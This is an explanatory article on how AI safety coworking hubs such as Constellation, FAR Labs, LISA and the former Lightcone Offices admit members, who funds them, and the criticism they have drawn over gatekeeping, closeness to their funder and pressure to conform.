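# Who gets to work in AI safety hubs: invitation-only offices and open coworking spaces

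## How does someone get into Constellation, FAR Labs or LISA?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over them. Many people in the field work for small non-profits, for universities, or alone on a grant, and a good number of them work from a few shared offices. A hub is a shared office that hosts people from several AI safety organisations, usually with meals, talks and visitors. Three well-known hubs are Constellation and FAR Labs, both in Berkeley, California, and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), near Old Street in London. Berkeley has had others, including the Lightcone Offices, now closed. Mox, in San Francisco, admits a wider range of people.

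Constellation, FAR Labs and LISA all choose whom to admit. Constellation leans towards invitation-based access, in which a hub admits mainly people whom it or its network already knows. FAR Labs and LISA use open application, which lets anyone apply. Both terms refer to ongoing access, meaning the right to use the office indefinitely, rather than to a visit or a fixed-term fellowship.

Many of the people who founded and use these offices come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good. The hubs post announcements, and their critics reply, on the movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, and on LessWrong, a site for essays on reasoning and AI whose users were worrying about AI risk long before most of the public had heard of it. As a result, most of the public information about admission comes from the hubs themselves and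 from posts by people who know them.

### Why share an office, and who pays for it

Constellation began as a side project of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. Redwood wrote that it created the office so that "longtermist" organisations, which give great weight to the long-run future, could share knowledge and work together. People from the Alignment Research Center, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy often worked there.

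In *Program Coordinator (UX)*, a 2026 job advertisement, Constellation argues that an office stays open long enough for working relationships and trust to develop, whereas a conference ends after a few days. Elsewhere, Constellation compares itself to Silicon Valley, where each new company made the place more useful for the next one.

LISA's founding team gave more practical reasons. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues argued on the EA Forum that researchers get less done alone and that an ordinary office suits this work badly. Some research conversations are too sensitive to have among strangers, and nobody at the next desk can spend ten minutes looking for holes in an idea about interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network). They also argued that new organisations struggle to find co-founders and first hires without a large network. These arguments come from people who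 run hubs and don't measure how much the shared office adds, though the mechanism is familiar.

Most of the outside money for these hubs comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It gave Constellation $3 million for its Berkeley office (Open Philanthropy, *Constellation — Coworking Space*, 2023), $3.2 million in general support (*Constellation — General Support*) and $16.75 million for programs and operating expenses (*Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses*). *Constellation — Coworking Space* mentions that some of the funder's own staff worked in the office. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of the funder's money, lists $1.7 million over three years for FAR Labs. LISA received £640,000 over two years (Open Philanthropy, *London Initiative for Safe AI — London Coworking Space*) and another £563,600 from Open Philanthropy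 in general support.

### Constellation

Constellation separated from Redwood in stages, with the handover in 2023, probably in the second half. Open Philanthropy still called Constellation a project of Redwood at the time of the June 2023 grant, when people from roughly 20 organisations used the office. Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*, a summary of the new body's tax filing, gives 2023 as the year the organisation formed and began operating, and shows that Redwood transferred the programme and $4.34 million to it. Holdings' *Constellation Institute Inc*, another charity profile, dates Constellation's tax-exempt ruling to January 2024.

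Constellation kept ties to Redwood Research, and Cause IQ still listed it as a subordinate organisation of Redwood in early 2025. Nate Thomas, a Redwood co-founder, ran Redwood for two years, then became chief executive of Constellation while chairing Redwood's board, according to his Redwood staff profile. Constellation's interim chief executive is now Nicole Ross, who previously worked at Coefficient Giving, among other places.

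It is also the largest of the three hubs, to judge by the figures they give. Constellation counts over 200 people a week from dozens of organisations, plus hundreds of researchers who come for shorter visits each year. (Its fellowship advertising speaks of more than 300 weekly visitors, which may be a different count.)

According to Constellation's *Programs*, the hub offers ongoing access to "established individuals and organizations in our network" whose work fits its mission and benefits from being near that network. This rule excludes newcomers, who are neither established nor in the network, and it doesn't specify how someone joins the network.

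The common label "invitation-only" is shorthand. According to the 2026 job advertisement, the new coordinator will help "evaluate membership applications, considering fit and theory of change". (A theory of change is an account of how work is supposed to achieve its aim.) So people do apply for membership, and staff judge their applications by at least these two standards. The advertisement doesn't show whether strangers apply, or only people whom somebody inside has already encouraged.

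People who don't know anyone there have a clearer way in through the fixed-term programmes. In October 2023, Constellation opened applications for two, the Astra Fellowship and a visiting programme for around 20 researchers, and it has added others since.

The visiting programme is now called the Visiting Fellowship. According to Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, anyone who works full-time on AI safety may apply, and a new cohort starts each quarter. Fellows stay three to six months, are expected in the office about three days a week, and may spend at most six months there in any two years. Constellation covers travel, housing and meals but pays no stipend, although it may help an applicant who needs funding. It also takes referrals by email, so a contact may still help. In a 2025 call for applications, Constellation described the ideal candidate as someone who already has funding and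 either has a mentor or can direct their own work, which excludes many beginners.

Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* suits beginners better. It offers five months in Berkeley with a mentor, $8,400 a month and, for those doing empirical research, about $15,000 a month of computing. Constellation asks for technical or other relevant expertise and a wish to move into the field, but doesn't require previous experience in AI safety. By its own count, over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, though that figure doesn't show how many would have done so without the fellowship. Coefficient Giving, Constellation's main funder, employs 13 of the 34 mentors listed for strategy and governance, so a fellow in that stream may well work under one of the funder's employees.

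Two more programmes serve people who are not primarily researchers. The Generator Residency, which Constellation runs with Kairos, another AI safety organisation, lasts three months and is for generalists, meaning people who organise events, support student groups or help new organisations to run. It took applications from anywhere in the world until late April 2026. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* reports that the first cohort had 27 residents. The incubator for new organisations has become the Founders Residency, in which Constellation takes three to six founding teams for six months. Applying is free and Constellation takes no equity. Applications for the January 2027 cohort have closed.

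AI companies also bring people into Constellation. OpenAI advertised a safety fellowship with desks there, running from September 2026 to February 2027, and Constellation's research staff support a similar programme for Anthropic.

A temporary place can lead to a lasting one. In a testimonial published by Constellation, Redwood researcher Alex Mallen credits the Visiting Fellowship with the move to Berkeley and the job there. Constellation chose the testimonial, and one example doesn't establish how often this happens. But organisations as well as individuals can hold ongoing access, so someone hired by an organisation that has it presumably needs no separate invitation.

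### FAR Labs

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, opened FAR Labs in March 2023. By that autumn the office had about 30 members, most of them from four anchor organisations, and FAR.AI then issued an open call for more. Applicants had to be actively working on AI safety, either technical or governance, or on something close to it such as field-building, advocacy or fundraising. FAR.AI gave priority to organisations. It hoped to add one to three of them and perhaps a handful of independent people, for a total of 40 to 50 members. It has since said that over 40 people work there.

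FAR.AI currently welcomes applications from individuals and organisations "committed to advancing trustworthy & secure AI", according to its *Programs*. It hosts visitors free for up to four weeks and prices longer memberships to cover its running costs. *Programs* does not name the people who review applications or repeat the old priority for organisations, which may or may not still apply.

An unknown researcher can ask FAR.AI for a desk, but for now FAR.AI considers researchers for grants only if experts with a strong track record have nominated them. It attributes this rule to its limited capacity to evaluate people.

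### LISA

LISA opened in September 2023 and filled up by word of mouth before it advertised. By early 2025, it housed organisations such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses. It also hosted half a dozen training and research programmes and individuals with ties to more than 50 other organisations and universities.

LISA has explained its selection more fully than the other two hubs. Fox and colleagues promised a "rigorous selection process" based on agreement with LISA's mission, research competence and cultural fit. Residents, who have permanent desks, would mostly need a track record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference, along with signs of humility and curiosity. LISA would ask for references from PhD supervisors, employers, or mentors at MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers. It would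 also consult an advisory board drawn from its member organisations, which gives existing tenants a say in who joins them. By 2025 the chief executive was responsible for coordinating admissions.

The hubs overlap in people as well as in funding. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, the register entry for LISA, lists six trustees, including Adam Gleave of FAR.AI.

LISA's membership types have changed since the founding post. It used to offer visiting, resident and organisation memberships, as well as an affiliate membership that covered talks and events. By December 2025, its *Membership overview* listed only visiting and organisation memberships. Visiting members can reserve a desk and join the hub's online chat, but LISA intends this membership for people who normally work elsewhere and come in occasionally. Organisation members get fixed desks, and private offices if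 any are free, and can run events. LISA may withdraw any membership at its complete discretion.

Independent researchers who want LISA as their main workplace no longer have a membership type to apply for, unless LISA makes individual exceptions. Their remaining options are to join a member organisation or enter one of the programmes in the building. One of those programmes, LASR Labs, took open applications until 20 September 2026 and chooses people by a skills assessment and an interview. LISA also invites outside programmes to ask for space.

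### The rules side by side

| | Constellation | FAR Labs | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | For ongoing access, mainly established people and organisations in its network; for fixed-term programmes, anyone who meets the conditions | Any individual or organisation committed to "trustworthy & secure AI" | Individuals for visiting membership; organisations for full membership; outside programmes for space |
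| Who decides | Constellation; its staff help to evaluate applications | FAR.AI, which names no reviewers | LISA; the chief executive coordinates, and the founding post gave member organisations an advisory role |
| Published criteria | One sentence for ongoing access; fuller conditions for each fellowship | Commitment to the field; in 2023, active work in it and priority for organisations | Mission, research competence and cultural fit; for residents, a track record or a reference |
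| Length of access | Indefinite for ongoing access; three to six months for fellowships and residencies | Up to four weeks as a visitor, longer as a paying member | No fixed term, but LISA may withdraw membership |
| Guests | Short visits for AI safety people and for experienced professionals from other fields | Free visits of up to four weeks | A few short-term visitors free; residents may host visitors |

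The table compares admission rules, not the chances of getting in. Constellation and FAR.AI don't give acceptance rates alongside their rules, and a hub that lets anyone apply may still reject most applicants.

### One applicant at three doors

Suppose a researcher wants a place to work in December 2026. She works alone, has published one paper on interpretability and knows nobody at any of these offices.

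She has almost no chance of ongoing access to Constellation, because one paper hardly makes her "established" and she has no connection to the network. She can write to the staff, who offer to help people unsure where they fit, and ask for a short visit. Her better chance is a fellowship. If she has a grant and works full-time, she meets the basic condition for the Visiting Fellowship, and she would be a serious candidate for Astra even without the paper. But the Visiting Fellowship's autumn intake has closed, so for now she can only leave her name on a form and wait for the next round. If she gets in, she will have a desk and meet many people over three to six months. To stay after that, she will need an employer in the building or an invitation.

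She can apply for visiting membership at LISA now. It would give her an occasional desk and some company, but LISA designed it for people with an office elsewhere, which she doesn't have. Under the founding post's standard for residents, a single paper would have been weak evidence of a track record, and she would have needed a good reference, perhaps from a former supervisor. She would now do better to apply to a programme such as LASR Labs, though its autumn deadline has passed.

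FAR Labs is the easiest of the three to approach. She can apply today for a free visit of up to four weeks, and her paper is decent evidence that she works in the field. A longer membership is less certain, because she would have to pay for it, and in 2023 FAR.AI had room for only a handful of people like her. The people she meets during the visit may be more useful to her than the desk, since over shared lunches and dinners she could meet someone able to write her a reference for LISA or refer her to the Visiting Fellowship.

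## Do selective offices create gatekeepers and an inner circle?

People who work in a hub may meet others there who are hiring, writing references or making grants. This access is a good part of why people want a desk there, and also why critics worry about who gets one. They describe gatekeeping, in which a few people control contacts, jobs, funding or information that others need, and an inner circle, a group whose informal ties give it influence or information that outsiders lack.

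Critics say that selective offices exclude and rank people, seat some researchers beside their funder, and pressure members to agree with one another. These complaints need separate evidence, because a hub could admit people fairly and still pressure them to agree, or the reverse. Nearly all the evidence is testimony from 2022 to 2024, and much of it is anonymous.

### Exclusion and status

A frank complaint about exclusion comes from Oliver Habryka, who himself excluded people from the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley. He led Lightcone, the team behind the offices. In October 2022 he wrote a long list of worries about the AI safety community, which he shared with the office's members the following January. Lightcone published it in March 2023 in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*.

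Habryka wrote that the inner-circle dynamics had "gotten a lot worse" now that Lightcone and Constellation existed and there was much more money and status around. Although he considered himself well informed, he had begun to worry about being left out of some important gathering or group. He feared that by founding his office he had entrenched a social hierarchy that had little to do with anything he valued. He had also given in to strong social pressure to keep out people who were interesting but slightly awkward, which he called "probably a terrible mistake".

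Habryka is a credible witness about his own office, since he was admitting a fault and had little to gain by it. His criticism of Constellation is less reliable because it was the other office in town and he gave no example from it. He also blamed the offices and the money together. He wrote before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, when its founder's philanthropy was still promising large sums to the field, so people might have started jostling for position even without new offices. Elsewhere in the list, Habryka suspected that some of his gloom came from watching his community become more professional, and noted that people in that mood tend to find fancy reasons for preferring the old ways.

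The pressure he described affects whoever decides who gets in, even when people apply through a form. A socially awkward applicant could fail LISA's test of cultural fit as easily as they could miss out on an invitation.

Being left out of an office only matters much if the office has something that is hard to get elsewhere. Constellation advertises that it hosts some of the world's "most influential and capable thought leaders" in AI safety, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 406*, a notice on a widely read blog, describes it as home to much of the field in the Bay Area. Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became METR, wrote in 2023 that working from Constellation had been very useful while the group was starting up. She added that its biggest single source of hires was Redwood Research's training programmes, together with people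 who had applied to Redwood or worked there, which supplied three employees and two people on work trials. Redwood ran Constellation at the time, but a person could have been hired this way without having a desk there.

Omega, an anonymous account that published critiques of AI safety organisations on the EA Forum in 2023, was concerned that Redwood had several roles. Redwood ran both Constellation and a bootcamp that taught machine learning to newcomers, and Constellation housed a team that recruited promising young people. Omega concluded that Redwood partly acted as a gatekeeper to the central institutions of effective altruism. Constellation has since separated from Redwood, but it still controls several ways into the field through its own fellowships and residencies.

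Outsiders can miss out on warnings about employers, as well as on jobs. According to Omega, people mostly criticise AI safety organisations in private conversations that junior people don't hear, so newcomers choose employers by fame and funding. This seems to me the most believable of the harms, because it can happen without any ill will.

There is also evidence against the idea that selective offices create an inner circle. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka's colleague Ben Pace thought that few new projects had come out of collaborations at Lightcone, except among people who already had a long history together. If he was right, the ties that mattered were older than the office, and a newcomer would have gained less from a desk there than outsiders might imagine. There may also be more than one circle. *aog's Shortform* distinguishes a cluster that works on practical safety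 techniques, around Constellation, Redwood, METR and the AI company Anthropic, from another around LessWrong and groups that want to pause AI development. Someone outside one may be well inside the other. That helps people looking for colleagues more than people looking for money, since one funder supports so much of the field.

### Sharing a building with the funder

Omega, a small group, published its critique of Redwood at the end of March 2023. The group's main writer had no background in technical AI safety but worked with a co-author who did. By Omega's count, Redwood had received about $21 million since 2021, all but a little over $1 million of it from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). About a third of the money was for running Constellation.

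The two organisations had other ties. Open Philanthropy funded Redwood and also paid it for the space that Open Philanthropy staff used at Constellation. One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on Redwood's board. Another Redwood board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and two of Redwood's leaders were or had been in relationships with a different grantmaker there.

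None of this shows that anybody made a dishonest grant, and Omega's argument doesn't depend on one. It runs roughly as follows.

1. A grantmaker who shares an office with a research group hears about its plans and its unfinished work over lunch, without waiting for a report.
2. The group therefore has less need to write its work up for people who don't know it.
3. Outsiders, including other donors and academics, then can't tell how good the work is, and so can't tell whether the grantmaker judged it well.
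4. A group elsewhere has to make its case on paper, to somebody who already knows and perhaps likes its competitor.

Omega had decent evidence that Redwood published little. Conferences had accepted two of Redwood's papers, but many other results were unpublished or appeared only on the Alignment Forum, a specialist site few machine learning researchers outside the community read. Redwood's closeness to its funder is one possible explanation, but a group with no friends at its funder might have made the same choice. Omega thought Redwood's main worry was the time it takes to write up results, since much of the research was meant to guide Redwood's own next steps. Omega estimated that writing up would take 10 to 20% of a project, and thought it worthwhile.

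Nate Thomas, then chief executive of Redwood Research, replied that growing too fast was probably Redwood's most important error, and that Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had raised concerns with him about it several times. So the funder's staff were using their access to criticise, as one would want from a well-informed funder, but Redwood grew anyway. Open Philanthropy also gave it a second $10 million in 2022, though it is unclear whether the warnings came before or after that grant.

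The discussion under the critique partly illustrates the fourth step. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, was disappointed that Open Philanthropy hadn't funded some academics he considered obvious choices. One of its grantmakers replied that nobody had turned them down. Steinhardt had sent a list of names late in 2022, when the grantmaker was busy with applications from groups that had lost money in the FTX collapse, and the emails to the academics had gone out too slowly or not at all.

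This is about the mildest form of favouritism. A grantmaker who is short of time can easily keep up with a group down the corridor, while a professor in another city waits for an email. One commenter cited the same shortage of time in Redwood's defence, arguing that grantmakers had enough money but too little time, so other labs would probably have received no more without Redwood. Another pointed out that Redwood had itself used up much of that time. I think the second commenter has the stronger argument, though neither had figures. Settling the question would require comparing grants to tenants with grants to similar groups elsewhere, which nobody seems to have done.

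Some of the ties have since changed. Redwood stopped being the funder's landlord when it handed over Constellation, which now describes itself as an independent research center. But the funder remains close to Constellation through its grants, its staff who are Astra mentors, and a former employee who is now Constellation's interim chief executive. It is unclear whether the funder's staff still have desks in the building, or how many of the personal ties remain.

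The complaint came up again in a broader form in late 2025, when Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* warned that funders and researchers who live and work in the same handful of buildings may mistake groupthink for truth. The article doesn't name Constellation. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so a grudge against it is an unlikely motive for the article. The people interviewed generally thought that those involved were handling their conflicts of interest in good faith.

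Transformer also quoted a defence of insularity. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, said that it is "just so much easier" to take on somebody you know, because a stranger has to be vetted first. That is true, and small organisations have little time for vetting, but it also puts strangers at a disadvantage.

### Pressure to agree

Omega also criticised the culture inside Constellation. More than ten people, five of them members, had told Omega that they felt pressure there to conform or defer, for example in conversation at lunch. Between five and ten people, two or three of them members, felt that others saw them more as potential dates than as colleagues, both at Constellation and away from it. Several people said they were uncomfortable using or visiting the office, and mentioned an unhealthy work culture and the small number of women and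 people of colour.

These numbers show that some people were unhappy, but not how common that was. Omega didn't report how many people it had asked or how it found them, and people with a grievance are the most likely to talk to an anonymous critic. On the day of publication, Omega also removed a complaint about unwelcome flirting after learning that the incident hadn't happened at Constellation, and it reworded other passages to separate what happened in the office from what Constellation's members did elsewhere.

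A forum user called Larks objected that the claim about deference was too broad to mean anything. Larks argued that every organisation pressures people to behave in certain ways, such as wiping down the exercise machines, and that every employer expects some deference to managers. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether what Omega had described was bad or ordinary. Omega agreed that it was hard to judge, and edited the post to explain that people felt they had to act in line with what they thought the funders and senior leaders wanted, and couldn't be as free or loose as they would like.

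That complaint is clearer, and it ties the pressure to the funder's presence. But Omega added that the pressure was stronger at Constellation than at Lightcone or at Open Philanthropy's own offices, which counts against this explanation. If people defer because funders are in the room, they should defer most in the funder's own building. And if choosing members produces conformity, Lightcone should have had plenty of it, because it also chose its members. The cause may have been something more particular to Constellation, such as its leaders or the number of senior people at lunch. Or the comparison may be wrong, since it rests on a few people's impressions.

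Barnes, whose group had worked from the office, reported the opposite experience. As a woman she felt very comfortable at Constellation, and had never felt she needed to defer or that people valued her for anything other than her ideas. She qualified this by noting that she was a close friend of people at Redwood, was happy to hold her ground, and sometimes failed to notice things that bothered others. She also thought pressure to balance the numbers of men and women could make things worse for her. She had seen places achieve balance by hiring women into non-technical jobs, after which people assumed that any woman there was non-technical.

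The people in charge said less. Thomas, in a long reply for Redwood Research, accepted many of the criticisms of its management and more or less apologised to staff who had had a bad time, but didn't address Constellation's culture or the ties to the funder. A commenter noticed that the funder ties were missing. A member of the team running Constellation wrote that the team cared a lot about making it welcoming, and suggested saving a fuller answer for Omega's promised post about Constellation. When asked about an anonymous feedback form, he said they had one for people inside, but it wasn't set up for outsiders.

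That post seems never to have appeared. Omega's list of posts has an introduction to the series and critiques of Redwood and of Conjecture, another AI safety company, but nothing on Constellation. After the Conjecture piece, Omega planned to critique Anthropic. Omega then announced a short break in *Omega's Shortform*, and a reader later told Omega they were sorry the series hadn't continued. The work had taken many weekends, and the hostile comments had hurt. So the fullest public case against Constellation is a few paragraphs in a critique of a different organisation, and Constellation's answer was on hold for the missing post.

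Omega's anonymity also drew criticism. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a reply on the EA Forum, accepted that anonymous criticism can be useful for whistleblowing and very sensitive matters, but appealed to the right to face one's accuser and called the practice an obvious route to abuse. The worry is reasonable because nobody can check Omega's motives or any ties it has to rival labs. But the people best placed to complain that a few people in one building influence jobs and grants have good reason not to sign their names. I would take the counts as true reports of what people told Omega, but put little weight on them as a measure of the office.

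Habryka had heard something similar about Berkeley as a whole. In his 2022 list, reproduced in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, he wrote that many researchers found it hard to think clearly in the social environment at the time, and that some reported having better thoughts after leaving the city or distancing themselves from the core of the community. He didn't know whether their work had improved. If it had, Berkeley and its parties might have been as much the cause as any office.

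A calmer discussion took place on LessWrong in 2024, after the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed. FHI was an Oxford research centre known for wide-ranging work on humanity's long-term prospects. Habryka posted *Express interest in an "FHI of the West"* to find people interested in building a successor. A commenter who had spent time at FHI, and whom another participant called Owen, said Constellation had some of FHI's virtues but lacked others. Someone asked which ones it lacked.

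Owen, who hadn't visited for a while, answered by imagining somebody walking in with a theory of how aliens might build artificial general intelligence. At Constellation, he said, people would chat about it for fifteen minutes over lunch, partly as a game and partly to ask how it helped, and then go back to work. At FHI, four people might spend three hours at a whiteboard on it, and one would offer to draft a paper. Owen also thought that questioning whether the risk from AI was real at all would have been more acceptable at FHI than at Constellation.

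A person who worked from Constellation and was closely connected to it replied that Owen had missed the main cause, which was the difference in jobs. FHI employed people to study whatever they liked, while most people at Constellation have jobs with narrower aims, so they go back to their desks. This person thought there was probably a cultural difference too, but a smaller one, and that Constellation might currently be the best place in the world to get good opinions about the aliens. Owen agreed that jobs mattered, but thought they did so mostly by shaping the culture, since at FHI even people hired for something else would quite often stop to argue about the big questions.

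I find the reply convincing about the aliens but less so about the doubter. A busy schedule explains why nobody spends an afternoon on a strange idea, but not why questioning the risk from AI should feel out of place, since that takes only a minute. Admission might explain that, even if nobody is pressed to conform. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary is unlikely to apply to Constellation, or to get in. FAR Labs also asks for commitment to the field, so opening applications wouldn't by itself bring in many sceptics.

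A hub may have good reason not to include outsiders at every meal. aog argues that close-knit groups with a shared framework are more likely to produce new ideas, because members can build on thoughts that an outsider would find odd. Owen valued Constellation's focus and didn't want to replace it with FHI's habits. Owen wondered whether Constellation might set aside some common rooms for looser conversation, but thought this would be hard unless the rooms had a strong identity of their own, and remained unsure about the idea.

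## Why do hubs choose their members?

Constellation, FAR Labs and LISA all practise curation, which means choosing members for their work, fit or conduct, even where they also charge. A hub with more applicants than desks could instead raise its prices or keep a waiting list. Constellation's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice for its programmes team, lists "network curation" among the team's tasks. This covers the policies and tools for selecting participants and the terms on which people and teams take part, so curation at Constellation continues after someone has a desk. The notice doesn't state those terms.

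### Chance meetings

Suppose an office has 100 members, and a chat over lunch is useful only when both people work on related problems. If all 100 do, the office contains 4,950 pairs who could have a useful chat. If ten work on something unrelated, the number falls to 4,005, so filling 10% of the desks with them removes 19% of the useful pairs. If only 20 members work on related problems, 190 pairs are left.

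Constellation makes a similar argument without the arithmetic. In *Network & Research*, Constellation describes its events as getting the right people into the same room, and writes that some papers exist only because their authors met at the hub. It features four papers there but doesn't say which began with a meeting.

Better evidence comes from outside AI safety. *Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2023) studied 251 startups at one of the largest technology coworking hubs in the United States. Neighbours often resemble each other because they chose to sit together, which makes it hard to tell whether they influence each other. This hub filled empty offices from a waiting list, so startups had little say in who sat next door. The researchers recorded when each startup adopted a web tool, such as an analytics service, that another startup on its floor already used.

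Startups within about 20 metres of each other influenced each other's choices. Beyond that distance, startups on the same floor had no more influence on each other than those on different floors, although a kitchen or other common area between them extended the range. This is good evidence for compact offices and shared meals.

The study by Roche and colleagues is weaker evidence for picking people who are alike. It found that closeness mattered most between dissimilar startups, especially when they went to the same social events. Startups that socialised also did better at raising money when their neighbours were moderately varied. But the hub specialised in digital technology, so even its "dissimilar" startups had a lot in common. Adopting a neighbour's analytics software is also very different from changing one's mind about how to make AI safe.

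That hub was somewhat selective, since its waiting list put technology startups ahead of service providers and local firms ahead of others. An AI safety hub could similarly check what applicants work on and then admit them in the order they applied. It would get most of the density it wanted without requiring people to be "established" or already in its network, as Constellation does for ongoing access. A fair objection is that this could admit poor researchers who add little for other members, but judging the quality of research is much harder than checking its topic.

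### Trust

People are more willing to show unfinished work to someone they expect to be discreet and reasonably kind about mistakes. Constellation argues that continuous contact builds trust in a way a conference can't. This is plausible, because someone who leaks a colleague's draft has to sit near that colleague the next day, and probably the next month, while a conference guest can leave.

Strangers who share any office for a year may come to trust each other, so trust built over time is a reason to let people stay, and only indirectly a reason to choose them. Choosing matters more at the start, before anyone has had time to earn trust, and for work where a single leak would do serious damage.

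Size is also a difficulty. Constellation's *Program Manager, Community*, an advertisement for a job it has since filled, gives the hub's weekly count as over 100 people. Its more recent advertisement, *Talent Mobilization Program Coordinator*, gives it as over 200. Few people can know 200 colleagues well, so members presumably discuss really sensitive matters in private. Constellation also admitted in the earlier advertisement that how people interact there, including the network's culture, had received little attention for a year or more and had never had a dedicated owner, so members had built whatever trust they had by then largely without a plan.

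### The Lightcone Offices

The fullest account of choosing members comes from the Lightcone Offices, which opened in Berkeley in August 2021. Lightcone wanted to find out quickly whether people would use a shared office, so it rented space from WeWork and opened in three weeks. Around 100 people eventually had more or less permanent access, and Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people used the offices in total, including guests and people who came to parties. Three organisations had their main office there, including FAR.AI, which opened FAR Labs in the month the Lightcone Offices closed.

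Ben Pace, who managed the offices, wrote in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that the team had mostly used three tests to decide whom to invite.

1. The team respected the person's work on reducing the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, or was excited about it.
2. The person or their organisation was in good standing in the effective altruism ecosystem. Widely read research counted, as did major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX, or a record of having made a lot happen. People who worked for such organisations, or were affiliated with them, could qualify through them.
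3. The person would not repel many of the others, for example by lacking basic social skills or scaring people, and had not broken important norms, for example by lying or committing sexual assault.

Pace wrote that the second test had "really dominated" his choices over the previous 12 months. This may be because looking up a grant or an employer takes a minute, while judging somebody's research requires reading it. The test also gave funders some control over admission, because a large grant counted towards getting a desk. A desk could in turn help its holder meet grantmakers.

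Pace did not think highly of many of the people who passed. He didn't believe they had come because they cared about ethics, and he wasn't aware that they had done great work or thought carefully about how they formed their beliefs. He wanted "a far more discerning boundary" around whatever he built next. Pace had done the choosing himself, and his complaint was that it had been careless. This suggests that being selective doesn't guarantee a good office, though it doesn't support admitting everybody.

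### What a desk costs

Lightcone paid $70,000 a month in rent, around $35,000 for food and drink, and about $5,000 for contractors. It estimated that its core staff's time cost roughly another $75,000 a year, or $6,250 a month. The total was about $116,000 a month, or roughly $1,160 for each of the 100 or so people with lasting access.

That is nearly $14,000 a year per person. A careful hub could spend less, because Lightcone estimated that its rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be, since it wanted to start quickly and be free to leave. With cheaper rent, the figure falls to around $930 a month. Either way, a free desk amounts to a small grant, and few funders award grants on a first-come, first-served basis. If one applicant would do much better work in the office and another would work just as well at home, it makes sense to choose the first.

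The hub could instead charge people. A member of the Lightcone team wrote in a later comment on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that the experience had pushed them towards charging whenever possible, even if some worthwhile arrangements then fell through. They said that charging had made the social dynamics less strange and less sycophantic at Lighthaven, the team's later venue. FAR.AI charged members from early on. According to its *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* (2023), members' dues funded the day-to-day running of the office, which broke even or lost a little money, while grants were meant to fund programmes and outside visitors.

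Charging a fee also favors people with a salary or a grant over people between grants, who can't pay it. In its founding post, LISA tried to reduce this bias by offering long-term residents rates that depended on their circumstances and inviting anyone who couldn't afford the fee to get in touch. LISA then has to decide who deserves a discount, so it is still curating its members, though on a smaller scale.

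### Keeping people out for the sake of the others

Lightcone's third test reflects a worry that one person who frightens colleagues may drive several of them away from a hub. The members with the most offers elsewhere can leave most easily. None of the hubs has published figures on how often members leave for this reason. But members do avoid offices they dislike. Some people told Omega, for example, that they were uncomfortable visiting Constellation.

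It is much harder to predict who will cause trouble. Pace usually read an applicant's public writing and then contacted a couple of references he trusted. In *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (September 2023), he described a case where this gave no clear answer. Two people from Nonlinear, another organisation in the same community, applied to visit for a week. The references they supplied were positive, but another contact strongly advised against inviting them and passed on complaints from former employees who didn't want to come forward.

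Pace had to decide whether to let the visitors from Nonlinear in before he could check the allegations against them, and either answer risked being unfair to somebody. He let them visit, reasoning that if vague, anonymous reports were enough to ban a person, people could easily abuse the system. On the first day, somebody else in the office told him they were extremely concerned about having the visitors there. Nonlinear disputes the allegations.

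The third test also groups people who lie or commit sexual assault with people who are off-putting. A hub can define and investigate lying and sexual assault, but whether someone is off-putting depends a good deal on who is judging. Habryka came to regret keeping out people whose only fault was awkwardness. A hub could handle most of these problems with clear conduct rules, short trial visits and a willingness to ask people to leave. LISA can already withdraw a membership at its discretion, but unpopular members have little protection unless the grounds for removal are stated.

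### Why Lightcone closed

Pace told members in January 2023 that the offices would close, and the last day was 24 March. Admission was only part of the reason. Habryka had seen the offices as a way to help a community that he believed was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had begun to doubt this before FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the collapse made him doubt it much more. He thought FTX was less of an outlier than one might hope, because he saw the wider community as somewhat deceptive and too aggressive in pursuing its plans.

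He also suspected that people worried about AI had helped found the leading AI companies, and that some safety research had drawn more investment into AI. If so, an efficient office full of excellent people might still do harm, and no admission policy could have resolved that concern for him.

Pace also had practical reasons. Lightcone was by then running a second site, and he thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week at the offices, and ideally half, to keep track of how they were working. The team also had little room to experiment, because it had promised people desks and then mostly had to leave them to work. He was disappointed by how little members invested in one another. Before the closure, he interviewed the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 other members, and learned of several good effects. The interviews left him more hopeful about building something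 similar later.

### Varied research and the problem of fit

LISA's founders had a reason to admit people who disagree with each other. In their EA Forum post, Fox and colleagues described AI safety as a field without an established framework, in which the most useful lines of research may not exist yet. They therefore planned to support a wide range of agendas "to decorrelate failure", so that one mistake wouldn't undermine all the research done there. They expected that if they diversified enough, some of the ideas would fail.

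Suppose a hub houses ten research agendas, each with a 20% chance of working. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is about 11%. If they succeed or fail together because they depend on the same assumption, the chance is 80%. Real agendas fall somewhere in between, but if a hub picks ten versions of the same good idea, the chance that all ten fail is close to 80%.

LISA also wants members who fit. It says on its membership page that it aims to balance growing a diverse community with keeping a "cohesive, research-focused, and mission-aligned identity". FAR.AI sought a similar combination in 2023, hoping to be "welcoming to many viewpoints" within the field.

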